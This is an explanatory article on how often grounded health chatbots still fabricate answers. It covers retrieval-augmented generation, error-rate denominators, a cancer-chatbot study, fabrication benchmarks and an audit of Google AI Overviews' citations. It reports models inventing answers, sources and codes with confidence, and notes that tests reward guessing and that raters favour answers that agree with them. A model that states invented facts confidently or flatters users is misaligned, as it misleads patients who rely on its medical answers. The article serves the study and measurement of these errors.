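# How often health chatbots that answer from trusted sources still make things up

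## How a grounded health chatbot works and what counts as a fabricated answer

A grounded health chatbot answers medical questions in ordinary language, using a set of documents that its developers chose in advance. This set, the *corpus*, might consist of national guidelines, a charity's web pages or a clinic's leaflets. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes each answer by predicting one word after another. Language models also produce false statements that read just like true ones. Researchers call these hallucinations, and developers supply the documents largely to prevent them.

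Several such chatbots cover sexual and reproductive health. *SARHAchat* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the University of North Carolina's nursing school. It runs on GPT-4, asks about a user's preferences and medical history, and recommends contraceptive methods from current US guidelines. *HerHealthGPT* (2026) presents a prototype that asks follow-up questions before it answers. The organisation that offers such a system to the public, its *deployer*, needs to know how often the answers are still wrong. Published figures vary a good deal, partly because the systems differ and partly because researchers define errors differently.

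### Why language models produce invented facts

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It learns spelling and grammar well because they follow patterns that recur constantly, but a stranger's birthday follows no such pattern. If the training text rarely mentions that birthday, the model will still complete the sentence with a date, because a date usually comes next. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

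The same group later published a theorem about this, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Divide all plausible texts into valid ones, V, and erroneous ones, E. Then set a test in which half the items are valid texts from the training data and half are random errors. The model's own probabilities serve as its answers: a text counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The theorem is:

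err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of test items that it misclassifies. δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training data. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E|, the ratio of right to wrong answers, is small, and pretraining tends to make δ small too. A model that cannot separate true birthdays from false ones will therefore generate false ones. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes error-free training text, so cleaner data would not remove the problem.

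The time limit for taking a common pill appears on thousands of pages, but a local clinic's phone number or a dose that a committee revised last month may appear on only a few, like an ordinary person's birthday.

Later stages of training reduce these errors, but the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer far more often and made many fewer errors, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

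*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two further explanations. The first is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. The second is that developers use human ratings in later training, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. But the paper also cites evidence that larger models have fairly good internal signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. A chatbot can therefore learn to decline some of the questions it would get wrong, but readers can't tell from an answer's fluency how uncertain the model was.

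### One question from start to finish

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the method that grounded chatbots commonly use. Software searches a document collection for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which uses them to write its answer. The researchers connected a model called BART to an index of Wikipedia. Human evaluators then compared 452 pairs of generated quiz clues and judged the RAG clue more factual in 42.7% of cases and the clue from BART alone more factual in 7.1%.

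Suppose a sexual-health clinic runs a chatbot of this kind. The clinic and the passage below are constructed for illustration.

> Ulipristal acetate is taken as one tablet up to 120 hours (five days) after unprotected sex. It may work less well if you used hormonal contraception in the past week. Levonorgestrel is taken as one tablet up to 72 hours (three days) after unprotected sex.

In this example, a user writes: "I've taken some of my pills this week but missed others. How long after sex can I take ulipristal?" The example takes its time limits from the NHS's *How to take the emergency contraceptive pill (morning after pill)* and bases its warning on Great Western Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust's *Emergency contraceptive pill with ulipristal acetate (UPA)*.

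Before she types anything, software splits the clinic's documents into short passages. Lewis and colleagues used blocks of 100 words. If the software cuts the passage above after its first sentence, the time limit and the warning end up in separate pieces, and a search may find one without the other.

A second model then turns each passage and the user's question into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The software multiplies each number in the question's list by the number in the same position in a passage's list and adds up the products. It keeps the passages with the highest totals, often five or ten of them. Because the totals measure similarity of subject, a leaflet that deals only with levonorgestrel may score almost as high as the right passage, since both are about pills, sex and hours.

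Next the software assembles a prompt, the full text that the language model receives. It contains the passages, the question and instructions, for example to answer only from the passages and to decline if they do not contain the answer. The model then writes its reply, and it can still draw on what it learned in training despite those instructions. Lewis and colleagues found that when none of the retrieved documents contained the answer, their system still answered 11.8% of the questions in one test set correctly, evidently from what BART had learned earlier. In a health chatbot, this means that text from outside the approved documents can enter the answer, and some of that text will be false.

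Some systems then use a *verifier*, which is a program or another model, to compare the draft with the passages. After this check, the chatbot sends the draft, changes it or *abstains*, meaning it declines to answer because the documents do not contain the answer.

A poor search at the start affects every later step. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, point out that the standard design searches once and cannot search again if the passages are inadequate. Supplying more passages helps only partly, because models often overlook relevant material in the middle of a long input. Newer "agentic" systems let the model search repeatedly and reword its queries, but an early mistake can then spread to later steps.

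Developers can use three kinds of safeguard. Retrieval puts relevant text into the prompt before the model writes. Output constraints limit what the chatbot may send, for instance to pre-approved text or claims accompanied by a word-for-word quotation. Verification compares the draft with the sources before the user sees it.

### Six possible answers

The table gives six replies that the clinic's chatbot might send after a search that found the right passage.

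| Reply | Does the passage back it? | Is it true? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Up to 120 hours after sex. It may work less well because you used hormonal contraception this week." | Yes | Yes | Supported |
| "Up to 72 hours after sex." | No, the passage gives 120 | No | Contradicted |
| The first reply, plus: "A copper coil is the most effective emergency method." | Not the added sentence | Yes | True but unsupported |
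| The first reply, plus: "Source: *British Journal of Emergency Contraception*, 2023." | Not the source | No such journal exists | Invented source |
| "Up to 120 hours after sex." | Yes | Yes | Missing caveat |
| "I can't find that in my documents. Please call the clinic." | Makes no medical claim | Makes no medical claim | Abstention |

A *fabrication* is a specific statement, name, figure or source that has no basis in the documents or in fact. Of the six replies, only the one with the invented journal clearly contains one. Its medical content is correct, so a grader who checks only the hours and the warning will find nothing wrong.

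The 72-hour reply is a different kind of inaccuracy. The model took a real figure from the passage but attached it to the wrong pill. A reply of 96 hours would be a fabrication, because that number has no source. Some graders would call both replies fabrications, since no source gives 72 hours for ulipristal. The user can't tell the two errors apart, and the harm is much the same. On the fourth day after sex, she might give up on a pill that could still work.

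The sentence about the copper coil is an *unsupported claim*, meaning that the supplied or cited source does not back it, whether or not it is true. This one is true, as both the NHS and the WHO's *Emergency contraception* (2021) describe the coil as the most effective emergency method. A strict grader will still mark it down, which is somewhat justified because the deployer chose the documents to control what the chatbot tells people.

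Conversely, a claim can contradict the supplied source and still agree with another respectable authority. The NHS page gives 72 hours for levonorgestrel, while the WHO recommends taking any emergency contraceptive pill as early as possible within 120 hours. The WHO advises a repeat dose if vomiting occurs within two hours of taking the pill, whereas Royal Berkshire NHS Foundation Trust's *Emergency contraception ulipristal acetate ellaOne* advises patients to make contact if it occurs within three. Graders who use different reference texts will therefore mark the same sentence differently.

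The short reply, "Up to 120 hours after sex", is an *omission* because it leaves out information this user needs, given that she mentioned taking some of her pills that week. The same reply could be adequate for someone who had used no hormonal contraception. A verifier that checks each claim against the passage will pass the reply, since its one claim is correct.

The abstention is neither a fabrication nor an inaccuracy, but it left the user without an answer that the passage contained. Abstaining would have been right if the search had failed. Any rule that makes a model abstain more often also withholds some right answers. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer 4,326 questions twice and abstain whenever the two answers disagreed. The rule reduced wrong answers in every model, but it also reduced right answers.

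Many medical studies use a wider category, the *clinically inaccurate answer*, which covers anything that clinicians judge wrong, incoherent, incomplete or irrelevant. It includes both the 72-hour reply and the one without its caveat. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses "hallucination" about as broadly, for any instance of "misleading medical content". Its five groups are factual errors, outdated references, spurious correlations, incomplete reasoning, and fabricated sources or guidelines. One of the six replies is a fabrication under the narrow definition, but two are hallucinations under the paper's definition, or three if the missing warning counts as misleading.

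### What the errors are divided by

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of things that could have been wrong:

rate = errors ÷ denominator

Researchers can calculate a fabrication rate using several denominators, such as questions, answers or claims. Suppose a tester asks the clinic's chatbot 100 questions, three times each because a language model may word its answer differently on each run. The chatbot abstains every time on 20 questions and answers the other 80 every time, giving 240 answers. Each answer contains five factual claims, for a total of 1,200. The graders find 18 false claims, spread across 12 answers to 8 of the questions.

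| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 18 false ÷ 1,200 | 1.5% |
| Answers | 12 with a false claim ÷ 240 | 5% |
| Answered questions | 8 with at least one bad answer ÷ 80 | 10% |
| All questions | 8 with at least one bad answer ÷ 100 | 8% |

All four rates are correct. The 5% rate applies to a person who asks one question, if her question resembles those in the test. The claim-level rate for the same replies is much lower, at 1.5%. Converting one rate to the other requires knowing how long the answers are and whether the false claims cluster. All four rates are also uncertain because they are based on so few errors.

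Abstention can distort the comparison further. Suppose the developers make the chatbot more cautious, so that it declines half of the 80 questions it used to answer, including 4 of the 8 that went wrong. The error rate over all questions falls from 8% to 4%, but the rate over answered questions is still 10%, because 4 of the remaining 40 go wrong. The chatbot is no more reliable when it does answer. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the *answer coverage*, the share of questions that the chatbot answers, which here drops from 80% to 40%.

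The *residual rate* is the share of answers or claims that are still wrong after every safeguard has run, and it is the figure that matters most to a deployer. It excludes errors that the verifier catches and removes.

### How unevenly studies measure these errors

Yang and colleagues had medical experts assess 169 conversations with each of the two reproductive-health chatbots from the start of this section, which are versions of the same system. Some conversations came from testing by health professionals and some used simulated patients. The earlier version, ChatGPT with the user's queries and the documents in its prompt, failed on medical safety in 25 conversations: 13 recommended a method unsuitable for the patient, 11 contained wrong or incomplete critical information, and one left out a health-screening question. The newer version, which adds a fixed sequence of stages and a structured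 store of guideline knowledge, failed in 3 (1.8%). All three were classed as wrong or incomplete critical information. Because that category combines errors with omissions, the result does not show whether the chatbot invented anything.

*HerHealthGPT* reports classification accuracy and user preference, not an error rate for answers. Across 540 messages, retrieval raised the share that the system assigned to the right category of concern from 54.1% to 59.3%, and 83.3% of 30 users preferred the version with retrieval. Neither result can be converted into a figure comparable with the 1.8%.

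This is typical of the field. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, a 2026 scoping review by Zhao, Miao and colleagues, examined 157 studies of healthcare RAG systems from January 2024 to mid-May 2026. Of these, 116 (73.9%) did not report checking whether the evidence supported the output. Among the rest, 20 checked whole answers, 17 checked single claims or statements, and 21 checked citations or sources, with some overlap. Only 12 tested whether cited sources were correct, the check most likely to expose the invented journal in the clinic example.

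Terms vary as much as methods, and the review separates four properties that studies often treat as one. Grounding means that the retrieved evidence supports the claims. Faithfulness means that the answer adds nothing beyond that evidence. Factuality means that the answer is correct by some outside standard. Citation correctness means that each source supports the claim it accompanies. The true sentence about the copper coil is factual but not faithful. Zhao and colleagues observe that "hallucination" scores may combine unsupported claims, factual errors, omissions and misplaced certainty.

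The reliability of the grading is also often unknown. People graded the output in 94 of the studies, but only 26 of those reported how well the graders agreed. Language models graded output in 41, and only 15 of those described any measure against the grading model's biases. Only 47 of the 157 studies measured the search step separately, so in most of the others a reader cannot tell whether a wrong answer came from a bad search or from bad writing based on good passages. These counts cover only what researchers reported, and some may have run checks they left out of their papers. Such omissions are less likely to explain why 140 studies evaluated their systems entirely offline and only three followed a chatbot or similar tool in real-world use.

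## A cancer-information chatbot limited to one trusted website

Japan's National Cancer Center runs the Cancer Information Service, a website for patients and the public. Medical professionals write its pages, and the centre reviews them before publication. Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (*Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, 2025) tested whether a chatbot that drew only on this site would make up less information than one that searched Google or had no source. They counted refusals as well as errors, so readers can use their tables to calculate the error rate per answer given as well as per question.

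### Six chatbots and 62 questions

The researchers tested six chatbots, pairing each of two language models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, with each of three sources of information: the centre's website, the top ten results of a Google search, and what the model had learned in training. The final 62 questions, all in Japanese, came from the centre's website and from Yahoo! Answers, a public question-and-answer site. The centre's website covered 31 of them, and the researchers confirmed that it had nothing on the other 31. Every prompt included the instruction "If you don't know the answer, just say that you don't know". Each chatbot received each question once, between May and September 2024, for a total of 372 replies.

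The researchers write in the abstract that two experienced clinicians reviewed every reply independently. But according to the methods section, one author with eight years' experience at a university hospital classified the replies and consulted a second author, a physician, about ambiguous ones. The researchers list the single reviewer as a limitation. The rate of agreement between reviewers can't be calculated because only one person classified every reply.

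A reply counted as a hallucination if it contained a name, term or event that does not exist, incorrect information, or an unsupported claim that could cause medical harm. One question asked for a hospital in a district of Sapporo that treats bile duct cancer. The two models that had no source both listed "Sapporo City Hospital", which the researchers classed as nonexistent. Another question asked which mushroom works best against cancer, and several chatbots recommended turkey tail, which the reviewer marked as lacking evidence. Some hedged replies also counted as hallucinations, such as a statement that sugar "may potentially" speed up cancer growth. The researchers put vaguer, less risky replies in a separate category of unclear answers.

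This definition covers more than fabrication, but it excludes omissions. The researchers describe 51 of the hallucinations as clear factual errors and 25 as confident statements without medical evidence, for a total of 76. Their tables add up to 72, and they do not explain the difference. Using either total, about a third of the hallucinations were unsupported claims rather than demonstrable falsehoods.

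On the 31 questions that the site covered, the site-only chatbot hallucinated in none of its replies with GPT-4 and in two (6%) with GPT-3.5. The Google-based chatbot hallucinated in 6% of replies with GPT-4 and 10% with GPT-3.5. On the 31 questions that the site did not cover, the Google-based rates rose to 19% and 35%, and the site-only chatbot declined every question with both models. The models without a source hallucinated in about 40% of their replies.

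### The price in unanswered questions

These percentages are hallucinations as a share of all questions asked, including those a chatbot declined to answer. Some of the percentages change a good deal when calculated as a share of answers given.

| Chatbot | Questions answered (of 62) | Answers with a hallucination | Share of questions | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre's site, GPT-4 | 22 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
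| Centre's site, GPT-3.5 | 30 | 2 | 3% | 7% |
| Google, GPT-4 | 30 | 8 | 13% | 27% |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 50 | 14 | 23% | 28% |
| No source, GPT-4 | 62 | 23 | 37% | 37% |
| No source, GPT-3.5 | 62 | 25 | 40% | 40% |

The change is largest for the questions outside the site's coverage. The Google-based GPT-4 chatbot hallucinated on 6 of those 31 questions, which gives the published rate of 19%. But it answered only 16 of them, so 37.5% of its answers contained a hallucination. GPT-4 with no source hallucinated on 11 of the 31, or 35%. Searching Google made the chatbot decline more of these questions, with no visible improvement in the answers it gave. For GPT-3.5, the rate per answer was higher with Google (11 of 22) than without (10 of 31), though with numbers this small the difference could easily be chance. Google seemed to help on topics the centre's site covered, where GPT-4 hallucinated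 in 2 of 14 answers with it and 12 of 31 without.

The site-only GPT-4 chatbot hallucinated the least, but it also answered the fewest questions, just over a third. It was right to refuse 31 of the 40 questions it didn't answer, because the site didn't have the information, but it should have answered the other nine. It therefore answered 22 of the 31 questions the site covered, while the GPT-3.5 version answered 30 of them but hallucinated twice.

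Coverage may be different for a deployer's own users. The researchers deliberately made half the questions fall outside the site's scope, and real users might ask such questions more or less often. They also wrote the covered questions by rewording the site's content, which probably made the right pages easier to find than a patient's own description would.

The value of a refusal also depends on what the user does next. Suppose everyone turned away by the site-only GPT-4 chatbot then asked GPT-4 without a source. At the rates in the study, they would receive about 11 hallucinations on the questions the site didn't cover and three or four on the nine it could have answered. Roughly 23% of the 62 questions would end in a hallucination, compared with 37% if everyone had asked GPT-4 without a source from the start. A refusal that gives the number of a staffed helpline would presumably do better.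 The site-only GPT-3.5 chatbot did something close to this for the Sapporo question. It declined to name a hospital and suggested the cancer consultation support centre.

### What zero errors in 22 answers can show

A chatbot with a real error rate of 5% will often get through 22 answers without a mistake. If p is the true error rate and the errors are independent, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

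(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 22 this gives 12.7%. Statisticians often use the shortcut 3/n, which gives 13.6% here. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

The 0% result is therefore compatible with a true rate as high as about one wrong answer in eight. The researchers would have needed about 300 answers without a hallucination to bring the upper limit down to 1%. The same method gives an upper limit of nearly 20% for the GPT-3.5 version, which had 2 errors in 30 answers. Both limits account for chance alone, and they hold only if the test questions resemble those of real users and the reviewer missed no errors.

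The improvement over GPT-4 without a source is much better established. On the same covered questions, GPT-4 alone hallucinated 39% of the time. At that rate, 22 answers in a row without a hallucination would happen about once in 50,000 attempts. The nine refusals may explain some of the gap, if those were the hardest questions, but they can hardly explain all of it.

### How retrieval fails

The simplest failure is a search that misses the right passage, and the nine unnecessary refusals seem to be examples of it. Nishisako and colleagues suggest errors in the search or in how the system had stored the pages. But the GPT-3.5 chatbot used the same stored pages and answered 30 of the 31 questions. We can't tell from the published counts whether the passages were usually adequate and GPT-4 refused too readily, or whether GPT-3.5 filled gaps from its training data and was mostly right.

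A long conversation can cause a chatbot's search to return the wrong passages. In *RAG in clinical practice*, Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot on European heart guidelines with GPT-5-mini and asked it the same question 100 times. The question was about blood-thinning drugs after bypass surgery. With no earlier conversation, 5% of the answers contained hallucinations. After ten earlier exchanges on related topics, 40% did, and the rate stayed between 37% and 44% with up to 50 exchanges. The software used the earlier conversation in its search, so it began to return passages that matched the earlier topics better than the current question. In the published example, it found advice for patients with stents. The model still answered the question about bypass surgery and added a grade of recommendation that was not in the passages it received.

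The 40% figure is for a single question, so it doesn't show how often such a chatbot errs in general. GPT-5 graded the answers against the retrieved passages, so some of the "hallucinations" may have been true statements for which the search had found no support. Still, Nishisako and colleagues asked each question on its own, and their test could not have detected this problem.

When a search finds only part of what the user needs, models tend to fill in the rest without a source. *RAGTruth* (2024) tested models of the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation and found that they added information with no basis in the supplied text much more often than they contradicted it, especially when answering questions.

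Retrieved passages may conflict or be wrong. Nishisako and colleagues did not check the pages that Google supplied, but they note that these included exaggerated claims and treatments without regulatory approval in Japan. Both Google-based chatbots recommended the turkey tail mushroom. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, also depend on the open web. Retrieval can also make a model less accurate. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites a comparison of three commercial models on antibiotics for preventing heart infections, in which retrieval lowered the accuracy of two and left the third almost unchanged.

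Occasionally a model has suitable material and still writes something else. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested whether models could match medical terms to their codes in SNOMED, an international catalogue of clinical concepts. Without retrieval, 11% to 19% of the codes the models produced did not exist. Retrieval removed nearly all of these errors, but Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet each still invented one code. Only restricting what a model can output, for example to pre-approved text, rules this out completely.

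### When the documents do not contain the answer

The remaining failure occurs when the documents have no answer and the model gives one anyway. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) introduced a test for this called RIKER. Software first fills a database with invented people, companies and transactions, then uses templates to turn the records into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. Some questions ask about a person or company that appears in none of the documents. Others ask for a detail that a particular document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no clause about pets. The right response is that the information is missing, so any specific answer is a fabrication. Software marks the answers against the database, so no human or model has to judge them.

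Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, ran the test on 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. With about 32,000 tokens of documents in the prompt (a token is a word or part of one), the best model, GLM 4.5, invented an answer to 1.19% of the absent-fact questions. Most of the other strong models invented answers to 5–7%, and the median was about 25%. Only 11 models could take 200,000 tokens, and at that length all 11 fabricated more than 10% of the time. GLM 4.6 went from 7% at the shortest length to 70% at the longest. These are best-case figures, since they use the settings that produced the fewest fabrications for each model.

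Llama 3.1 70B answered about 90% of the single-document questions correctly, but it invented answers to roughly half of the questions whose answers were not in the documents. An organization that tests its chatbot only on questions its documents can answer would not notice this weakness.

The site-only chatbots in Japan were each asked 31 questions whose answers were not on the site, and they declined to answer any of them, even with GPT-3.5. The formula for zero errors gives an upper limit of about 9% on each chatbot's error rate, well below RIKER's median. One likely reason is that their questions were easier to recognise as unanswerable. A search of a cancer website for the best mushroom or a hospital in one district will probably return passages on plainly different subjects. RIKER's missing facts closely resemble facts in its documents, which contain many similar people and leases. The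 equivalent for a health chatbot would be a question about one drug's side effects when the documents describe those of a closely related drug.

In RIKER, Roig also put whole collections of business documents into the prompt, while a health chatbot usually supplies a few short passages, so the results for 32,000 tokens are more relevant than those for 200,000. The fabrication rates also apply only to questions that the documents don't answer. If a fifth of users' questions were of this kind and the model invented replies to 6% of them, these fabrications would affect 1.2% of all questions.

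Newer commercial models do better on average, but their results vary widely. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, August 2026) tested models with 204 questions about figures missing from the relevant document. GPT-5.5 responded correctly 98.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5, which worked through the task as an agent, made no errors. The test is an industry research firm's own and much smaller than RIKER, but it suggests that the choice of model still matters a great deal.

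### What retrieval adds to a better model

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were already old when the Japanese study appeared in September 2025. Retrieval has fewer errors to correct when a model makes fewer on its own. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Versus GPT-4o for Patient-Facing Gynecological Cancer Information* (Pearson, Reyburn and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o alone with a version that retrieved passages from two British charities, Macmillan Cancer Support and The Eve Appeal. Seven specialist nurses read pairs of answers to eight common questions and scored each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The researchers did not tell them which version had written which answer.

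The version with retrieval scored 24.2 out of 30, compared with 21.5 for the version without it. The rating for providing sources and references accounted for 2.2 points of the 2.7-point difference. Accuracy rose only from 3.98 to 4.14, with a confidence interval for the gain of −0.05 to 0.37, so it may not have improved at all. The retrieval answers were also harder to read and about a fifth longer.

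An automated grader did find a clear gain in accuracy, from 4.06 to 4.82. But the researchers built this grader from the same retrieval version of GPT-4o that wrote half the answers. Eight questions are also too few to reveal an uncommon error, and an average accuracy score does not show how many answers contained made-up information. The nurses' ratings show that retrieval made the answers easier to trace to a source, but not whether it made them safer.

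Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, measured accuracy and hallucination separately. They asked five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, 50 questions about the German guideline on oral cancer, with and without passages from the guideline. An automated grader found hallucinated content in 42% of the answers without the guideline and 4% of those with it. Hallucinations fell in all five models, but accuracy improved substantially in the weaker models and little or not at all in GPT-5 and DeepSeek. Average accuracy can therefore stay almost level while invented details drop sharply, and a similar drop might not show in the nurses' scores for GPT-4o.

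The remaining 4% is also more informative than the Japanese 0% because it comes from newer models and many more answers. The search had a recall of 92% within the top five passages, meaning it missed about one in twelve of the passages it should have found. A better search might remove some of the remaining errors.

### How often current models err without sources

The 42% is close to the Japanese figure of 40% for models without a source, but this doesn't show that models stopped improving, because the two sets of questions were different. Many of the oral-cancer questions were about the exact strength of a recommendation or the level of evidence behind it, details that few patients would ask about and few web pages repeat. The Japanese questions were ones the public might type into a search engine. No study has repeated those 62 questions with current models, so it is unknown how the 40%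 would change today.

Results on other medical questions depend heavily on how obscure the facts are and what counts as an error. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote the medical questions in *HalluHard* from published guidelines, continued each conversation for three turns and required a citation for every factual claim. A claim failed if its reference was wrong or did not support it. GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode failed on 74.0% of claims without web search and 48.8% with it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 85.6% and 29.2%. A model working from memory could fail by citing the wrong guideline for a correct dose, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the medical advice was false. They are, however, a good reason to distrust references that a chatbot supplies from memory.

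By contrast, Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models without web access hallucinate only about 1% of the time on LongFact, an older test built on well-documented topics. This difference fits what Kalai and colleagues found about rare facts. A current model may explain what chemotherapy is almost without error and still invent a SNOMED code.

Errors are also becoming less common from one release to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the new default model for paying ChatGPT users, made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than its predecessor on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. OpenAI chose prompts on which models were likely to fail, so the underlying error rates do not describe ordinary use. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that the share of real health answers with at least one flagged factual problem fell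 by 71% in two months. An automated monitor flagged the problems, so both the old and new rates miss any errors it cannot recognise.

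## Google's AI Overviews on health questions

The AI Overviews above Google's search results use retrieval-augmented generation, but they draw on the open web rather than a set of documents chosen in advance. Google's Gemini model writes each Overview and usually attaches links to its paragraphs and bullet points. About 2.5 billion people use AI Overviews each month.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues at Northwestern University sent 3,611 health questions to Google over three days in September 2026 (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). They checked whether the cited pages supported the Overviews' statements and, separately, whether the answers met physician-written standards. Because they measured both on the same answers, they could also test whether well-supported answers were more accurate.

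### HealthBench and its scores

The questions came from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians wrote criteria for grading the replies. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a Chinese test, language models generated most of the HealthBench conversations.

Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. An answer might gain 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. GPT-4.1 decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is:

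score = points for all criteria met ÷ total of the positive points

Suppose a rubric has three criteria, worth +7, +5 and −8. An answer that meets the first and last scores (7 − 8) ÷ 12, or about −8%. An answer that meets only the first scores 7 ÷ 12, or about 58%, even if everything in it is true, so a HealthBench score is not the percentage of statements that are true.

Scores also depend on the grading model. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that one OpenAI model scored 6.9 points higher when Gemma 4 31B did the grading instead of GPT-4.1. *GAPS* (2025), which presents another medical test, argues that the rubrics are not formally tied to published guidelines or graded evidence, so the physicians use their own judgement to decide what a good answer contains.

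Agnoli and colleagues kept the English questions about health problems and dropped administrative tasks and questions too vague to answer. The median question had 31 words, which is long for a web search, and some questions combined several messages from one conversation.

### Which pages Google cited

Overviews appeared for 3,481 questions (96.4%). The researchers compared the pages the Overviews cited with the first five ordinary search results, leaving out videos. The Overviews cited 44.4% of those top results. Cleveland Clinic pages made up 8.0% of the ordinary results but 4.7% of the Overviews' citations, and NHS pages made up 3.1% and 1.5%. The commercial publishers WebMD and Healthline had larger shares in the Overviews than in the ordinary results.

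A program then scored every readable page on six yes-or-no criteria from two established checklists for health websites, such as whether the page has a visible date or a named author with credentials. The Overviews' sources scored lower than the ordinary results on four criteria and about the same on the other two. The differences were small. The largest was in authority, where the Overviews' sources averaged 0.59 and the ordinary results averaged 0.64.

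The Overviews cited no sources in 327 cases (9.4%). The rate was 17.6% for high-risk questions and 6.4% for low-risk ones. The researchers assigned the risk levels themselves by grouping HealthBench's seven themes. High-risk questions were those about possible emergencies and those where an oversimplified answer could omit something crucial.

Much of this gap probably comes from question length. Among single-message questions of 44 words or fewer, 7.5% of the high-risk Overviews had no citations, compared with 4.3% of the low-risk ones. A person who types a short question about an emergency therefore has much less than a 17.6% chance of getting an Overview without sources.

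### How many statements the cited pages supported

The researchers treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement. They downloaded the pages cited for it and ran HallOumi, a publicly available model that compares text with source documents. HallOumi processed each page in overlapping sections and estimated the probability that each section supported each sentence. A sentence passed if this probability reached 50% for any section, and a statement counted as supported if at least half of its factual sentences passed. A bullet point with two factual sentences could therefore count as supported even if one of them had no support.

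One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages said this. HallOumi and the human coders both marked the statement as unsupported.

| Statements in the Overviews | Number | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 5,735 | 23.8% |
| Cited and not supported | 6,440 | 26.8% |
| Cited, but a page was unreadable and the others gave no support | 2,618 | 10.9% |
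| Factual, with no citation | 4,996 | 20.8% |
| Headings and conversational text | 4,271 | 17.8% |

The main result is 5,735 ÷ (5,735 + 6,440), or 47.1% of the cited statements that HallOumi could check. This denominator omits the 4,996 factual statements without a citation. A reader can't trace those to a source either, and adding them lowers the rate considerably:

5,735 ÷ (12,175 + 4,996) = 33.4%

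The share of cited statements supported by their sources would be 56.5% if the unreadable pages supported all 2,618 unresolved statements, and 38.8% if they supported none.

### Correcting for the checker's own errors

HallOumi also makes mistakes. Two coders checked 100 statements by hand, one checking 60 and the other 40, and disagreed with it on 19. In 16 of those, the coder found support that HallOumi had missed, so the 47.1% figure is probably too low.

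The correction requires the checker's sensitivity and specificity. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly supported statements that it marks as supported, here 51 of 67 (76.1%). *Specificity* is the share of truly unsupported statements that it marks as unsupported, here 30 of 33 (90.9%).

The checker's "supported" pile contains the supported statements it recognised and the unsupported ones it wrongly passed:

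observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate then gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

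With the audit's values, this is:

(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.380 ÷ 0.670 = 56.7%

The cited pages supported an estimated 56.7% of the checkable statements and did not support the other 43.3%. If uncited factual statements are also counted, the corrected support rate falls to about 40%.

The confidence interval for the 56.7% is 45.3% to 68.6%. Before the correction, it was only 46.1% to 48.2%, because HallOumi had checked more than 12,000 statements. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the interval must also include the uncertainty in the sensitivity and specificity. In this audit, both were estimated from 100 statements, and their uncertainty accounts for nearly all of the interval's width. Testing more Overviews would barely narrow it, but hand-checking about 500 statements would narrow it to about five percentage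 points either side.

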